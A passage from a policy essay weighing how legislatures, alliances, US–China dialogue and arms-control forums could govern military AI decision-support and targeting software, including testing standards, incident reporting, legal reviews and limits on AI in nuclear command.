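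NATO decides by consensus, so the United States could block such a standard. Smaller allies may also hesitate to question software that their main protector uses. The Pentagon is extending its joint command network to allies under the name Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Fujimoto and Benz note that Congress's audit office recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon set up a way to share lessons from this work. If allies receive those lessons, they would at least learn which errors American officers have already encountered.

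An alliance rule gives Russia and China no assurance, and they might reasonably think a NATO testing standard would help the alliance field military AI faster. The standard would still protect civilians from some errors.

### What legislatures can do

A legislature can order an army to disclose its files, refuse to fund a system, send auditors to examine it, and punish officials who lie about it. It also decides by majority, so a single objector cannot block a decision. No international body in the table has any of these powers.

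Few legislators know much about language models, although they can get help. Fujimoto and Benz cite a proposal by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison for Congress to establish a commission of AI, military and policy experts. The harder problem is that some legislatures have less control over their armies than others. China's legislature does not independently check the army, so an American law would restrict only one side, as opponents in Congress would quickly point out. That objection is stronger against a ban on ranking targets with AI than against a duty to test the software, because an army benefits from finding its own errors even if its rival has no such rule.

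### Warning a rival about an incident

The US–China dialogue is the natural place for incident notices because it already has a channel and lacks only a definition of what to report. Both governments have given reasons for wanting such notices. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned of "strategic miscalculation" from military AI. It also quotes Bessent's explanation that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency".

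The most practical first step is a shared list of incident types. Melanie Sisson's essay in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection by members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, provides material for one. She separates technical failures, such as a model error or a distorted signal, from government actions that disrupt or destroy something, whether on purpose or by accident. In his reply to Sisson in the same collection, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, proposed a list that sorts incidents by risk, number of foreseeable cases and how soon they might happen.

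In the case of the false report about the Chinese ship, Sisson's scheme would usefully classify the chatbot's mistake as a technical failure. The analyst's decision to put the answer into the standard report format does not fit neatly into any of her categories, because nobody disrupted or destroyed anything until the planes took off. Negotiators would need to add a category for human reliance on a wrong answer.

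Kahl also wants the two governments to protect the channel by promising not to use AI to imitate each other's communications and by agreeing on ways to verify a voice or a text. This is sensible because a faked call during a crisis could do more damage than an unanswered one.

Even a genuine call might fail to persuade. Fujimoto and Benz draw on an argument by the researcher Chris Meserole that governments usually settle misunderstandings by presenting evidence until they agree on an explanation. A government may be unable to explain why its model failed or to promise that it will not fail again, in which case blaming the software would sound like an excuse. As a partial answer, Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the dialogue, proposes that armed forces log AI errors by type and record cases in which a system's decisions differ sharply from what its operators expected. A log started before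 the crisis would be better evidence than an explanation written during it, if the armed forces that kept it were willing to share any of it.

### Testing standards that rivals can share

The safety institutes are best placed to write test methods, and defence ministries would have to run the tests. As a modest first step, Kahl proposes that the United States and China exchange their principles for testing AI in intelligence, command and weapons systems and document their procedures, without sharing code. Boulanin and colleagues recommend that international organisations help countries pool resources for testing and evaluating AI, which would help states that cannot afford their own laboratory.

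A recent American chemistry test shows how governments could share a test's method while keeping its contents secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that the company Scale AI developed with the American institute. Experts wrote the questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Scale then tested about 30 leading models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best model answered roughly 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

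Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. A test for command software could work the same way. Two governments could agree on a common format for trials in which officers look for errors planted in intelligence summaries, and each could write the summaries from its own classified material. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says his company could build similar tests in any field the government chose. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the method is not specific to chemistry.

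One objection is that better tests could encourage armies to use AI more widely, which may leave both sides less safe. China also argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, and it could see a standard written by a network without Chinese members as such a pretext. It would therefore help to begin with Kahl's two-way exchange and bring in the network's methods later.

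Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, want AI researchers to take a leading role in this sort of work. In a June 2026 paper, they argue that arms control experts cannot yet say what they would need to verify in an AI model, and that researchers should help define it. Governments would then have to agree which parts of a system an inspector may see, such as training data, code or logs. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge the standard criticism that such openness reveals weaknesses an enemy could exploit. They also concede that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and see confidence-building measures as another tool. Their case for involving researchers early is still convincing, because the testing methods would take years to develop even if governments agreed tomorrow to use them.

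### Legal review of decision support

Article 36 leaves weapons reviews to each state, and no forum in the table could take them over. A forum could still settle whether software that recommends targets needs a review. REAIM is the best candidate because it already covers decision support and because willing governments can act there without the others.

As a small first step, a few of the 35 governments that signed in A Coruña could publish a statement that they review targeting software before use and again after a change of model. Simmons-Edler and colleagues have proposed including systems that contribute to decisions or advice on lethal force. In the autonomous weapons talks, France has asked for reviews of modified systems. Governments could combine these two ideas without waiting for a treaty.

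Sun would go further and require that a person take part in or supervise target identification in lethal operations. He warns that in many systems the human role amounts to "formal approval or symbolic oversight", so a government should have to show that its officers have real control. This is a notable position for a Chinese participant, although he does not speak for Beijing. Legal reviewers could apply this standard by asking how long officers spend on each recommendation and how often they reject one.

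Critics can fairly say that such reviews would be secret and that each government would judge itself. A ministry in a hurry might also decide that its new tool merely "summarises" information and needs no review. Published criteria would not prevent this, but auditors and allies could check the tool against them.

### A ban on particular connections to nuclear command

The five recognised nuclear powers could negotiate a ban on connecting AI to specified parts of nuclear command, probably after the United States and China agree on the wording. Kahl suggests that the two countries add to their 2024 pledge a promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Jiang's red lines would also prevent AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons.

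Neither proposal covers a connection inside a country's own system. A ban on such connections would have to name them. For example, it might prohibit any general-purpose model from authenticating a launch order, or prohibit one model from interpreting both satellite and radar warnings. A 2023 bill introduced by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have done part of this in the United States by denying federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill concerned only launch, so it would not have applied to warning systems.

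Perry World House launched a project in November 2026 to find measures of this kind. Its researchers want ideas that could work in both the short and long term, and plan to consider from the start what Beijing, different leaders in Washington and the other nuclear powers might accept. They doubt that the Cold War model, built for two superpowers, can be adapted to three. One obstacle they name is that states like to keep their options open while they are still adopting a technology. This applies well to command software, because a government that has not decided how it wants to use language models in early warning will be slow to rule anything out.

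A ban also assumes that negotiators can tell where nuclear command begins, which is becoming harder. Fujimoto and Benz report that the Pentagon's plan to join up its command networks includes integrating nuclear command and communications. Sun points out that some satellites, missiles and bombers serve both nuclear and conventional missions, and he thinks that trying to separate them may be impractical or even counterproductive. He would rather help governments judge in real time what a rival's activity means. His argument weakens the case for a general rule that keeps AI away from nuclear command more than the case for a ban on a single function, such as authenticating a launch order, because that function remains identifiable whatever network carries it.

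### What suppliers should have to disclose

Only legislatures can impose disclosure duties on suppliers. The White House Accord depends on voluntary commitments, although Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) observes that such commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign, so the Accord might eventually affect how Palantir's conduct is judged.

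The closest thing to an official first step is a White House review. In October 2026 President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. Its work includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Reporting breaches is narrower than reporting model errors, such as bad summaries. Congress could widen the duty by requiring developers and contractors to tell the Pentagon about known errors in their models and every change to a model in use.

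An inspector general or Congress's auditors would be better recipients of those reports than the obvious choice, the Pentagon office that supports Maven. The department renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports. The office is supposed to put AI first throughout the armed forces, so it has little reason to publicize a model's failures.

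Suppliers can object that they often cannot see how the military uses their models, which is a good reason to divide the reporting duty. The developer would report what it knows about the model, the contractor would report changes to the platform, and the armed force would report errors in use. Companies may also fear that a list of weaknesses would help an enemy, so the list should be classified rather than left unwritten.

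Drafters would also need to define AI carefully. Trump's order on the new terminology gave his science adviser until late November to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence", and Arnold & Porter point out that a broader or narrower definition could change which products existing laws cover. A duty tied to what the software does, such as recommending targets, would still apply if the terminology changed.

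### One new body or a division of labour

Some of the experts would prefer a stronger international institution to this patchwork. Xiao Qian, another Chinese member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, wants the two governments to explore an "authoritative international mechanism" to regulate AI-related behaviour under the UN. Fujimoto and Benz also think new governance institutions will probably be necessary.

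The main advantage of a single body is that it could follow a model from the developer to the commander, which neither of the UN's two tracks can do. It would use the same definitions throughout. It could also employ permanent technical staff, which would help countries that cannot send experts to five different meetings.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent. Its members have never agreed on a formal system for checking compliance, despite decades of negotiation. Fujimoto and Benz attribute this to the mix of governments and private companies involved, the spread of research skills around the world and the many peaceful uses of the technology. All three factors apply to AI, and software is harder to inspect than a laboratory. A new body would also need the consent of the same governments that have kept the autonomous weapons talks under a consensus rule.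 They would probably insist on that rule again, or on a clause excluding military use.

Several institutions could begin dividing the work without a founding treaty. The US–China dialogue could define an incident while REAIM's remaining members worked on legal reviews and a parliament wrote a disclosure law. If one effort failed, the others could continue. Boulanin and colleagues support closer coordination among existing organisations, though their subject is civilian AI and its effects on peace. The obvious defect is that this arrangement is close to the current one, which has left command software largely ungoverned. Governments could also keep taking each proposal to whichever forum was least likely to adopt it.

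The division of labour is still the better choice for the next few years because it requires much less agreement. But it also needs a place where governments must state which body is handling each task. A First Committee working group could provide this even under a consensus rule, since it would only have to keep a public list. If the entry for "testing of decision support" were empty, drafters would find it harder to write that other forums are dealing with the matter.

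Scientists could start sooner than diplomats. Fujimoto and Benz recommend meetings between AI researchers and arms control experts, modeled on the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists together during the Cold War to reduce nuclear danger. They also mention a proposal for major AI conferences to build consensus on policy, with the UN's climate panel as a model for assessing the evidence. Scientists at such meetings would have no authority over any army and could not obtain classified error rates, but they could design the trial with planted errors, run it on volunteers using public models, and publish the results before the autonomous weapons group reports in 2028.
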